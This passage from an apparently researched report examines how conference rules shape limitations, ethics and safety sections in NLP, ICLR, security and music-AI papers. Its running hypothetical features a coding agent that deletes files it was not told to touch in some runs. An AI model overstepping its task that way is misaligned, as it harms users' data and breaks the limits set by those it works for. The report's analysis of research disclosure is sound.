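Limits of scope, meaning that a paper tested only certain models, tasks, languages or datasets, appeared in about 30% of the sections from 2020 and more than 65% of those from 2025. They overtook methodological constraints as the most common type at EMNLP 2022. Among scope limits, those on the size of the models tested grew fastest, from 11% of sections in 2022 to 17.5% in 2025. Limits on the languages covered stayed at 13%, so the ACL chairs' warning about English-only disclaimers doesn't seem to have made them rarer. Some authors may have started explaining why the language mattered, but their sections would have been coded the same way.

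Researchers in different areas reported much the same limitations. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas on 40 types of limitation, and only 32 of the 1,160 pairs differed significantly from the field-wide average. Most of the exceptions make sense. Papers in human-centred language technology mentioned societal and ethical risks 5.8 times as often as expected, and papers on summarisation mentioned relying on automatic scores 3.3 times as often.

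In 90 papers from 2025, or 1.4%, the authors included the required section but stated no limitations in it. Some wrote only that they might extend the work to further cases, leaving readers to infer that they hadn't tested those cases.

### Do the numbers show decay?

The requirement has not collapsed. Limitations sections have stayed about the same length, the number of types of limitation per section has not fallen, and compliance has improved, even though EMNLP accepted about 50% more papers in 2025 than in 2023. If authors had learned that nobody punishes a thin section, the sections should have become shorter or covered less.

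The increase in variety is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Most of the rise from 1.63 to 3.02 types came before 2023, while the sections were becoming mandatory and the list of codes was growing. Fewer than 300 of the 16,067 sections date from before the rule, about 77 of them from 2020, and all of those were voluntary. The list of codes grew after the first round, which can make later sections look richer. When the researchers tested the model on passages that people thought needed a new code, it used an existing one about 35% of the time. The fairest comparison therefore starts in 2023, when both conferences had the rule and the longer list of codes applied. Since then the average has risen from 2.89 to 3.02 at EMNLP and has not changed at ACL.

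If statements of scope are replacing accounts of what is wrong with the method, the cause could be decay or a change in who writes limitations sections. Authors know which models and languages they tested, so a sentence about scope takes a minute to write and admits no fault in the method. They may be learning to satisfy the rule with little effort. But the early sections came from the small minority who had chosen to write one, probably because they had a particular weakness to report. Once everyone had to write one, the average would have shifted towards scope even if no author had changed habits.

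Authors also have good reasons to write about scope. ACL Rolling Review tells them to reflect on it and tells reviewers to watch for claims that go beyond the evidence, such as a conclusion about language models in general from tests on small ones. Resources matter too, because large companies can better afford to test big models. Scope limits appeared in 63.6% of papers with no author from a large company and in 56.6% of papers written entirely at large companies. We would have less reason to expect that difference if the sentences were only copied phrases.

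The 97% figure also makes the uniformity across research areas look more telling than it is. With so many comparisons, the researchers had to set a strict threshold for significance. The average area in their sample had about 230 papers, so a type of limitation found in 2% of papers would have needed roughly three times its normal rate in an area that size to stand out. Many real differences must have been too small to detect. Where limitations really are equally common across areas, the reason may be that researchers in most areas now use the same few language models and run into the same problems. The comparison also pooled the years, so it can't show whether the areas have become more alike.

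None of these figures measures specificity, and boilerplate is a failure of specificity. Take two invented sentences:

> We tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so our findings may not generalise to larger ones.

> We tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the gain shrank from six points at 1 billion to two at 8 billion, so it may vanish in larger ones.

Both are about model size and would count as limits of scope. The first could appear in a thousand papers, whereas the second would deter anyone planning to use the method on a large model. If every author switched from the second kind of sentence to the first, the share of scope limits would stay the same. A keyword count would not detect the switch either, since *BAGELS* (2025), a study of how to extract and generate limitations automatically, notes that words such as "bias", "dataset" and "generalizability"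 are standard in these sections.

Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge that their codes captured "what is said rather than what is true". A section that lists three minor limitations and leaves out the serious one will still count as having average variety.

Language models make the trend harder to interpret because they changed both the research and the writing. More authors now study models too large for them to test fully, so more of them have a good reason to mention model size. Many also draft with the help of a model, which can supply three plausible limitations for any paper. The EMNLP 2022 sections are the only large set written under the rule before chatbots became a common drafting tool, since final versions were due on 21 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thaeprasit and colleagues have published their dataset, so someone could apply the specificity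 and swap tests described earlier to samples from EMNLP 2022 and each later year.

### Soft landings and preemptive buffers

Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what authors write next to the limitations they admit. In what they call a "soft landing", an author follows a limitation with something gentler, such as a plan or an excuse. For example, an author might write that a translation system fails on poetry, then add that poetry is a promising direction for later work. In a "preemptive buffer", the author gives the good news first, for example by reporting that a system beats all its rivals before saying that it is slow.

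To test whether these patterns could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the codes within each paper 2,000 times. Of the non-limitation material directly after a limitation, 40.2% was future work, compared with 32.8% in the shuffled versions, and 19.7% was justification, compared with 17.0%. Of the non-limitation material directly before a limitation, 17.5% was strong results, compared with 11.8% by chance. Strong results were most often used as a buffer before admissions that a method had performed poorly, coming directly before 23.3% of them, compared with 9.1% by chance.

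The differences are real but mostly modest, and they don't prove that authors meant to soften anything. It is natural to name a problem and then say what one would do about it. Still, a reader who skims may remember the plan better than the problem. Ending on a plan would be more troubling in a safety section, because a plan to prevent a harm doesn't protect people who use the system now.

### Whether anyone does the promised work

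In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) traced 72,070 plans for future work from 23,113 papers published between 1979 and 2025. About half were plans to fix a limitation of the original paper. For each plan, the researchers gathered later papers that cited the original or had similar content. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge from the abstracts whether any of these later papers did the proposed work, at least in part.

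By this measure, later papers took up 50.0% of the plans, with a median delay of two years. The figure is rough. Two people checked 200 of the model's judgements and agreed only weakly, at 0.38 on a scale like alpha's. The stricter of the two accepted 73% of the model's positive verdicts, which would lower the overall rate to about 37%. The researchers had also told the model to discard vague remarks such as "Future work is needed", so the sample excluded most of the emptiest promises.

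Of the four kinds of plan, plans to fix a limitation had the lowest rate, at 44.7%, and plans to apply a method to a practical task had the highest, at 65.8%. Fixes may be harder, and they make less attractive papers. Among 14 themes, the one closest to safety, defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave), had the lowest rate, at 37.3%.

The original authors seldom carried out their own plans. When a plan had a follow-up, the later paper shared an author with the original in only 5.3% of cases, and in 93.1% it shared none. Combined with the overall follow-up rate, this means the authors visibly carried out fewer than three plans in 100. The true number must be higher, because Boriceanu and colleagues counted only follow-ups at ACL, EMNLP, NAACL (the North American ACL conference) and the journal TACL, so they would have missed an author who fixed the problem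 in a NeurIPS paper or a software update.

The original statement may not have prompted the follow-up, either. Thousands of people work in this field, and someone will try an obvious extension whether or not an earlier paper suggested it. If a team's safety section leaves safeguards to future work, readers should assume that the team probably won't build them and that nobody else has agreed to.

### Admitting a limitation and admitting a danger

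The ACL Rolling Review submission checklist has separate questions about limitations and risks. The guidance on limitations covers strong assumptions, the scope of the claims and the conditions that affect performance. The guidance on risks covers disinformation, surveillance, privacy, unfair treatment and security attacks. For the coding agent described at the start, "we tested only Python" is a limitation, and "the agent deleted files it had not been told to touch" is a risk.

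Authors have more reason to admit the first. A statement about Python narrows the paper's claim and protects them from reviewers who might accuse them of exaggerating. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to write and saves an average of 30 minutes of argument. In the toy model, c is then 0.25 and s is −0.5, so the author will write it even if no reviewer ever checks and it has no other benefit. A statement about deleted files doesn't protect the authors in this way. It takes longer to establish, because the team has to test for the problem, and it gives reviewers a new reason to worry about the paper.

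The papers from EMNLP 2025 fit this account. Every accepted paper had a limitations section, yet Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work in the conference's checklists, some of them no doubt rightly. Compliance with the limitations rule is therefore a poor guide to how the same people would respond to a question about harm.

Limitations sections rarely mention dangers. In ACL papers from 2021 to 2025, about 1.5% of these sections mentioned possible misuse, and a similar share mentioned societal and ethical risks. Authors could instead discuss dangers in a separate, optional section on ethical considerations. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that the absence of this section is not grounds for a full ethics review. An author who doesn't mention a danger may therefore attract less attention than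 one who describes it.

Attracting attention has had mild consequences. At EMNLP 2022, the ethics committee considered 150 flagged papers and fully reviewed 22 of them. It recommended conditional acceptance for 15 papers, whose authors all made the required changes, and it rejected none. Authors could hardly have known in advance that the consequences would be mild, and even a conditional acceptance means extra work in the last weeks before publication.

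Encouragingly, Thaeprasit and colleagues found that when authors raised privacy, security or toxic output in their limitations section, they were about twice as likely as chance would predict to next describe something they had already done about the problem. The counts are small, at 80 transitions for privacy and security and 57 for toxicity. The few authors who choose to mention a danger may also be the ones who have dealt with it.

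Organisers who wanted a safety section could copy the heading, the extra space and the automatic rejection from the limitations rule. The instruction to reviewers is harder to copy. A reviewer can usually overlook an admitted limitation, since the paper may still be sound within its scope, but some admitted dangers ought to affect whether a team publishes its method or releases its model. Reviewers would need to credit the authors for admitting a danger while still judging whether they had done enough about it.

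## ICLR: what authors change after an ethics flag

Authors can describe a danger well and still leave the research that causes it unchanged. To find out whether they do, someone has to compare versions of a paper from before and after it was criticized. ICLR is the best place to do this because it publishes rejected papers along with their reviews.

### An optional statement and a two-question form

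In its guide for 2026 authors, ICLR recommends but doesn't require an ethics statement for papers that raise questions under its code of ethics. The statement can be up to one page, outside the page limit, and can cover topics such as harmful applications, privacy, security and research on human subjects. Authors who see no such issues can leave it out, though they must confirm that they have read the code and follow it. In the code, ICLR expects a discussion of wider impacts "whenever necessary". Authors therefore have no reason to write boilerplate when they have nothing to report, but they can also easily stay silent when they do.

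ICLR chose the opposite approach for the use of AI tools. For 2027 it requires a section on their use, and the template includes what ICLR calls a "boilerplate disclosure" to show the expected level of detail. Authors need not follow its format. ICLR plans to make the 2027 submissions public after its decisions on 9 December, and a researcher could then count how many authors copied the disclosure.

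Reviewers can raise an ethics flag whether or not the paper has an ethics statement. In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR asks them whether the paper may violate its code of ethics and, if so, why. The area chair then works with the programme chairs and the ethics board to resolve the case.

Few flags have led to a full discussion among specialists. ICLR reported that in its 2023 round, five chairs sorted 190 flagged papers and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. ICLR accepted five papers on condition that the authors addressed the committee's concerns. It gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so a flag on a paper likely to be rejected might never reach an ethics specialist.

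After the decisions, ICLR leaves every reviewed submission online with its reviews and the authors' names, even if the authors withdrew it. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, a policy most researchers would prefer. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias*, surveyed 2,385 conference participants and found that only 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected papers.

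### Following flagged papers to their next version

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues used this record to trace what happened after a flag. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 public reviews, and found that 2,498 papers, about 5%, had been flagged. The public data for 2021 contain no flags. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but the conference also grew rapidly in those years.

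Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change the title, abstract or team before resubmitting, so the researchers couldn't just match titles. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. This produced 6,618 candidates, which they ranked by similarity and publication year. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and confirmed 446 as later versions of the same project.

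They then compared the two versions of each paper using the method described earlier. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they give no figure for how often they agreed.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
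| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows add up to the 76 papers, or 17%, in which the research itself changed. Some of these teams added safety evaluations, checks for data leakage or new procedures for labelling data. Others introduced consent or review by an ethics board, removed details that identified people, or changed who could access the data.

### Better wording and better research

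Rewording a paper can still produce a substantive statement. Suppose a reviewer flags the coding agent from the opening example because it might delete files. The team could respond in several ways:

- It adds a sentence urging users to take care. This is a rhetorical change, and the sentence is boilerplate.
- It takes a figure from its appendix, that the agent deleted files without being asked in 3% of runs, and puts it in a prominent warning. This is also a rhetorical change, because the research is the same, but the statement is now substantive.
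- It runs a new test with protected files. This changes the methods.
- It releases the agent only with a lock on everything outside the project folder. This changes the procedures.

The 153 reworded papers may therefore include many useful warnings. Nishi and colleagues accept that such revisions can improve a paper, but they wanted to know whether flags influence research. Somebody would have to reread the new passages with the swap test in mind to learn how many were substantive.

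### Concessions that lapse after rejection

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They chose 11 in which the research seemed to have changed, six in which the relevant practice already existed, and eight with no apparent change. Because they chose this mix deliberately, the proportions aren't representative of flagged papers in general.

In these histories, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version of the paper. Nishi and colleagues don't say how many did this. Other authors disputed the criticism, treating it as a disagreement about the conventions of their discipline.

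Authors have a good reason to concede during the discussion. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that a thoughtful reply can raise the scores of borderline papers. If ICLR rejects the paper, the reviewer who raised the concern has no more influence, and the next conference's reviewers may not notice the problem. Authors who then drop the concession are not necessarily dishonest, since they may have offered an extra experiment only in exchange for acceptance.

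The ethical concern was also seldom what kept a paper from being published, since in most of the histories only one reviewer had raised it. In one case that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others, who had no ethical objection, gave it a 4 or 5. A team revising that paper for another conference would have good reason to start with the technical complaints.

The largest group of flags comes from the 2026 conference, which was unusual because a malicious user leaked the identities of authors and reviewers during the discussion period. ICLR (2026) froze the discussion and returned all scores to their values before the authors' replies, so reviewers could no longer raise a score in return for concessions. Authors who had already replied could not have known that this would happen.

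Three authors agreed to be interviewed. One described the revisions as "mostly metric based" and thought peer review served mainly to filter papers. Another rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

The remaining interview is harder to interpret. This author called several of the concerns fair but considered the central criticism a matter of presentation, and described review as an "editorial process". Even so, the team recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, which was a large addition to the research. They also rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and cut the part that reviewers had focused on. The cut kept that part from readers without necessarily changing what the team did. Strict enforcement of a safety section could have the same effect if a team responded by deleting the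 experiment that had revealed a danger.

### How much weight the 17% can bear

Three-quarters of the rejected or withdrawn papers, 1,411 of 1,857, have no confirmed later version. Some teams may have abandoned a harmful project because of the flag. That would be the strongest effect a flag could have, but this method can't detect it. Flags would have stopped or changed 80% of the research if every missing project ended that way, and 4% if none of the missing projects changed at all. Both extremes are implausible, but the study can't show where the true figure falls between them. Many of the missing papers may still reappear, because 44% of the flags date from 2026 and those authors had less than a year to publish a new version.

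Some flags deserved no response. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in about a quarter of the flagged main-track papers at NeurIPS 2022, and in 50 of the 81 flagged papers on datasets and benchmarks. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, a forum report of a meeting at the conference, mentions false positives there too. It also reports that organisers said language models had written some of the ethics reviews.

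In other cases, the paper needed only better wording. If a team had approval for its study but forgot to say so, one added sentence solves the problem. Suppose a quarter of the 446 flags were groundless and a third of the rest called only for clearer writing. Then about 223 papers would have needed a change in the research, and 76 changes would be 34% of that number.

Without a comparison group, the flags could look more effective than they were, because authors also revise unflagged papers between conferences. If 10% of similar unflagged papers gained a safety evaluation or a stricter release policy anyway, the flags would account for only seven of the 17 percentage points. Papers for this comparison should be easy to find, because flags depend so much on who happens to review a paper and ICLR publishes the unflagged papers too.

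Only three of the 25 invited authors took part in the interviews, so their answers can suggest why authors ignore flags but not how common each reason is. The most important finding is probably that 217 papers had no relevant change, even in the wording. Groundless flags could explain all 217 only if about half of all flags were groundless. In 2022, about half were groundless in the NeurIPS datasets track, but not in the much larger main track.

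### What this means for a safety section

A safety section puts less pressure on authors than an ethics flag. A flag means that a reviewer, who influences the paper's score, has publicly named a particular concern, whereas authors can complete a safety section without anyone objecting to it. If authors seldom change finished research after an objection, they will probably change it even less often in response to a heading in a template. Nishi and colleagues pooled their data across years, so their results bear on whether statements are useful but not on whether they decay.

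But a required section would reach many more papers than ethics flags do. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. If a safety section led to changes in 1% of them, 195 papers would change, slightly more than the 187 that would change if 17% of that year's 1,100 flagged papers did. Authors would also know about the section in advance and could address a risk before submitting, whereas a flag arrives after the experiments are finished.

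The concessions that lapsed are a reason to judge a safety section by what the team has already done. A plan to add safeguards later is worth little if the paper is rejected and nobody checks the next version.

### Carrying flags to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors who resubmit a paper disclose any earlier ethics flags. These authors would confidentially state the category of the concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the matter, while the technical reviewers and area chairs would learn nothing about the earlier review.

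The secrecy is important because knowing a paper's history can bias reviewers. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers. Those told that a paper had been rejected elsewhere scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 41% of respondents ranked this bias as the most important effect of publishing rejected papers. A curious reviewer could also look up an ICLR flag despite the secrecy.

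Disclosure of old reviews would have to be compulsory. ICFP, a conference on functional programming, let authors upload theirs but dropped the option in 2020 because nobody had used it, according to Stelmakh and colleagues.

The extra reading would be manageable. If about three-quarters of the papers flagged in 2026 were rejected or withdrawn, as in the full study, roughly 820 papers would carry a flag. Even if all of them went to one conference with as many ethics reviewers as NeurIPS had in 2025, each reviewer would have one or two to read.

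Unfair flags are a bigger problem, because they would also stay with a paper when it is resubmitted. Conferences could carry over only the flags that a specialist had confirmed, but if specialists concentrate on papers likely to be accepted, as they did at ICLR in 2023, many rejected papers will have no confirmed flags. Lasting flags would also discourage candour in safety sections. Organisers could reduce this effect by exempting risks that authors had described themselves and taken reasonable steps to address.

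### Reviewing earlier and matching reviewers better

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their plans. A board at Stanford University has tried something similar with grants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that researchers had to describe a project's risks to society, and their plans for reducing them, before they received the money. The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year.

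In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project. Of 16 who gave interviews, four could name a concrete change, including one who was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell. Another said the panel's concerns might have made a difference, but the team had already collected the data in question. Four out of 16 isn't much higher than 17%, though the figures aren't comparable, because the first comes from researchers' own accounts and the second from reading papers.

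Early review takes a lot of people. The board had about 15 panellists for the 35 smaller grants. At that ratio, ICLR would need more than 8,000 panellists for its 2026 submissions, and even more to cover projects that never become papers. A conference could probably staff early review only for a few high-risk topics, and would first have to decide which ones.

Better-matched reviewers might persuade authors who now dismiss ethical criticism as a misunderstanding. One interviewed author complained that reviewers repeated objections to text the team had already changed. But experts are scarce, and ICLR warned in a post on its 2027 submission rules that a fast-growing field may not have "enough eyes" for all its papers. It reported that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author serving as an ICLR reviewer.

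A separate ethics committee limits the number of experts needed, but *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) points out that it can delay decisions and that ordinary reviewers will fail to flag some of the papers the committee should review. A specific safety section would help reviewers flag papers and help organisers match them with experts. If the coding-agent team wrote that its system could help a novice produce malware, the organisers could send the paper to a security researcher without waiting for a flag.

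## Security and music conferences: prescribed content and optional pages

A conference can try to prevent vague answers by telling authors exactly what to write. Leading computer-security conferences are the most prescriptive. ISMIR, a music-technology conference, is among the least prescriptive and offers authors an optional extra page for ethics.

### What the security conferences ask for

The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, run by the computing association USENIX, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). USENIX had the most detailed rule for 2026. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* required an appendix of up to one page, titled "Ethical Considerations", in every submission. Unless authors could justify another approach,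 they had to cover:

- everyone the research might affect, including the team itself, companies and society at large
- how the work and its publication might affect each of them, counting violations of rights as well as tangible harms
- what the team had done to reduce the harms, and which harms remained
- why the team had decided to do the research and then to publish it

The team with the coding agent might write that it locked everything outside the project folder, and that anyone who downloads the code can remove the lock. Authors have little reason to volunteer that the lock can be removed, so it helps that the rule requires them to disclose it.

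USENIX also tried to prevent stock answers. It told authors that following an earlier paper's procedure was not enough, and that they shouldn't make a decision first and then look for an ethical argument to support it. The chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate or misnamed.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the conferences' rules for 2026:

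| Item | USENIX Security | S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate titled section | required | required | conditional | conditional |
| Stakeholders | required | not listed | conditional | not listed |
| Benefits and harms | required | conditional | conditional | required |
| Mitigations | required | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Misuse | conditional | not listed | conditional | not listed |
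| Possible rejection for non-compliance | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Conditional" means the item applies only to some papers or the conference merely encourages it. At CCS, for instance, only papers with potential ethical concerns needed the appendix, and the template referred authors to the USENIX policy for details. None of the four conferences required every paper to discuss misuse, although a discussion of the harms of publication would often cover it.

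The entry for S&P is uncertain. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that only USENIX had made the section mandatory. They analysed calls for papers only up to the 2025 conferences, so S&P may have introduced its rule later.

### Why security researchers started earlier

Security researchers had a shared set of ethical principles, the Menlo Report, by 2012, eight years before NeurIPS first required an impact statement. This is probably mainly because security research can hurt people while it is still going on. Hantke and colleagues trace the debate to the 2000s, when researchers argued over whether they could infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or study leaked personal data. In 2015, the Encore project's method of measuring web censorship raised fears for users in repressive countries. Machine-learning authors more often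 publish a general method, and any harm may come years later, to people with no obvious connection to the paper.

The best-known case came in 2021, when S&P accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without the developers' consent. The developers objected, and the authors withdrew the paper. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), their university's ethics board had decided the study did not involve human subjects. That helps explain why security conferences now want authors to reason about harm themselves, even if they have a board's approval.

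Organisers wrote down their ethical expectations partly because the conferences had grown. Senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that programme committees had once been small enough to discuss every submission in one room, where somebody could raise an ethical concern in passing. USENIX first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, and the other three conferences followed by 2017. S&P and USENIX set up ethics committees in 2022.

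### How the papers changed

To see whether authors had changed as well, Hantke and colleagues searched the four conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "ethical concerns" and "review board". These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of papers in 2024, with CCS lowest at 16.5% and USENIX highest at 28.3%. Part of the rise may reflect growth in human-participant studies, whose authors have long had to discuss ethics.

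Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from 2024, when the conferences only recommended discussing ethics where relevant. They found no ethics discussion in 839 papers (73%). Of all the papers, 270 (23%) had a separate ethics section, and 159 (14%) discussed balancing or reducing risks. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 88% discussed ethics, compared with 21% of the rest. Most of the papers without an ethics discussion were theoretical or proposed designs and detection methods, so many of their authors may have had little to report.

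The next year, USENIX required authors to discuss ethics even if they thought the subject did not apply to them. In the August 2024 version of its call, USENIX listed new ethics guidelines and an "Extra page to discuss ethics considerations" in the summary of changes, but did not say there that the discussion was compulsory. Authors who read only the summary could have thought it was optional. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. By the chairs' count, rejections for breaking any submission rule fell from 245 in that cycle to 105 in the next.

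Authors evidently learned quickly to include the section. It is harder to tell whether they learned to write it well, and there seems to be no published comparison of the sections' quality in 2025 and 2026.

### Reflection and copying

The closest substitute is Hantke and colleagues' interviews with ten senior and ten junior security researchers. More than half said ethics sections helped them think about their work. One researcher had thought more about ethics for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers.

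But two junior researchers described copying from other papers or having a language model write the section. One described repeating "the same words again again again". People who agree to an hour-long interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so copying may well be more common outside the sample. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse their passwords.

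A programme chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections. Six interviewees thought some work, such as cryptography, did not need a detailed discussion of ethics, and half complained that conferences changed their guidelines every year. The best argument for a universal rule came from another researcher, who said the worst ethical problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. Those authors would leave out an optional section in good faith.

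A thin section doesn't always mean that the authors gave the matter little thought. Sri Ramulu and colleagues concluded that published papers omit many of the ethical discussions that teams may have had. Interviewees in the later study rejected a badge for profound ethical considerations partly because the text may not show how much effort went into it. Similarly, the swap test can identify boilerplate but not what the authors discussed before writing it.

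Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would work through questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that their paper needed no discussion. The researchers also suggest that ethics committees check random samples of papers, because technical reviewers may not flag a problem. The random audits in the earlier toy model would serve the same purpose.

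### The mandate ends at USENIX

USENIX has since dropped the requirement for its 2027 conference, where the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". It still requires an appendix on sharing code and data. USENIX didn't explain the change, but it expects work that uses established methods to need little ethical analysis, and it wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. The chairs can still reject papers on ethical grounds.

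The mandate therefore covered only the 2025 and 2026 conferences. As with the NeurIPS statement, its withdrawal doesn't prove that the sections had become empty, but it allows a comparison between 2027 and 2024, when the section was also optional. If two compulsory years formed a habit, far more authors should include the section in 2027 than in 2024. The comparison would be imperfect because USENIX now encourages the section more strongly, but a return to the 2024 level would suggest that the mandate had not changed the norm.

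### Papers on agents that attack computers

Happe and Cito studied 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 in which researchers built language-model agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. These are the papers for which a safety section seems most obviously necessary. Happe and Cito found 35 of them in the academic database Scopus and the other 19 by following citations to two early papers.

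Happe scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules, marking most as explicit, partial, absent or not applicable. Two language models scored the same papers, and both researchers reviewed every conflict but did not report a rate of agreement.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for the experiment itself | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 68% |
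| The possibility of misuse | 57% |
| Both good and bad effects | 44% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a decision to proceed | 7% |

Of the 31 papers that acknowledged possible misuse, 24 reported no concrete measure against it, and 15 of those lacked even general advice for defenders. A concrete measure could be restricting access to the code for safety reasons, disclosing a weakness to someone who could fix it, or giving defenders advice specific to such agents. Nearly all the papers described how the team protected its own laboratory. The nanoscientists in the British grant trial had likewise focused mostly on laboratory safety.

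Papers that published their code or their agent's prompts recognised the risk of misuse more often (19 of 27) than papers that published neither (12 of 27). Open release benefits other researchers, so a team can consistently recognise the risk and still release its code or prompts, but a paragraph about misuse is not a sign that the team held anything back.

The 15% is partly a result of strict classification. In 23 papers, the authors did not say whether their code was available, and some may have withheld it for safety. On the most generous assumptions Happe and Cito tried, 70% of papers had some countermeasure and 96% recognised the risk. The true share with countermeasures is probably well below 70%, since teams also withhold code for commercial reasons or because it is untidy. Requiring authors to state on a form whether they had restricted access, and why, would settle the matter for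 each paper.

Most of these papers predate the 2026 rules, and many are preprints that never had to meet them, so the audit can't measure how well the rules work. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing stakeholders and harms. The 2026 USENIX rule did cover mitigations, but authors could comply by listing a harm as unmitigated. Such a listing is still useful because reviewers and users can see which protection is missing.

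### ISMIR's extra page

In 2024, ISMIR let authors add a page on ethics outside the length limit. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) found in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* that only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Six of the 37 statements contained no ethical discussion beyond approval by an ethics board, and two others only denied any problem or described who owned the data. The other 29 (22% of all papers) discussed possible ethical consequences. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020, so having a whole page didn't lead authors to write more.

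Copyright was the most common concern, in 13 of the 29 statements, followed by the displacement of musicians and other workers, in eight. Only three mentioned the effect on the climate, which Barnett and colleagues think is relevant to most AI music research.

They also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 13 of which had an ethics statement. In one of their examples of an effective statement, Thickstun and colleagues explained that a model trained mostly on Western music would complete pieces according to Western rules of composition, which a musician from another tradition can check. Other teams wrote only that their training data contained biases, and a user can't learn from that what music the model will produce.

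Authors also used the statements to defend themselves. The team behind the Moûsai system disclosed that it had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify, but argued that its use of them was "exempted from copyright infringement" without discussing what that use might mean for the musicians. Another paper warned that generative models could create unfair competition for artists. Barnett and colleagues point out that all 25 papers could have said the same, so the warning fails the swap test.

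The researchers want audio conferences to require the extra page and to show authors excellent examples from earlier years. Authors might also have to submit the statement with their abstract, a week before the paper is due. This would separate the statement from the final rush to finish the paper, but a week is too short to change the research. To make statements more specific, the researchers suggest estimating the energy used in training by multiplying the number of processors by their power and running time. For example, eight 400-watt processors running for 100 hours would use 320 kilowatt-hours.

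### What a compulsory statement changes

Another music conference, New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), already requires an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues found a statement in 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025. Many statements were a single paragraph that closely followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went beyond funding and participant recruitment.

Those are largely the subjects NIME asks about. Its guidelines list funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, followed by anything else that "helps ethically situate your research". Authors addressed the listed subjects and mostly added nothing else. If ISMIR required a page without asking what the team had done about a harm, it would probably get more statements, but few would describe mitigation.

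Most papers leave optional space unused, even in very different fields. At ISMIR, 28% of papers included a statement, close to the 27% of security papers that discussed ethics in 2024. Fewer than one in ten language-technology papers had a limitations section before the ACL conferences required it. Some of the papers without a statement didn't need one. To learn how many, experts would have to read the 96 ISMIR papers that lacked one and list any specific risks they found.

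Comparing the two fields by how often authors report a mitigation would be unfair. Security researchers have an established practice of reporting a weakness to the people who can fix it, and 257 of the 1,154 papers from 2024 mentioned doing so. A music researcher worried about session musicians losing work has nobody comparable to notify and can't fix the problem with a software update. NIME authors work closely with performers and often discuss ethics elsewhere in the paper, so their short statements understate what they considered.

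Machine-learning papers include both kinds of problem. The coding-agent team can test a lock on protected files, but a team that makes all language models slightly cheaper to train may have no specific safeguard to offer. A safety section could ask both teams what they had done to reduce risk and what risk remained, as long as reviewers accepted "nothing yet" as an answer to the first question when it was true.

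## Forms that ask specific questions: x-risk sheets, impact templates and claim inventories

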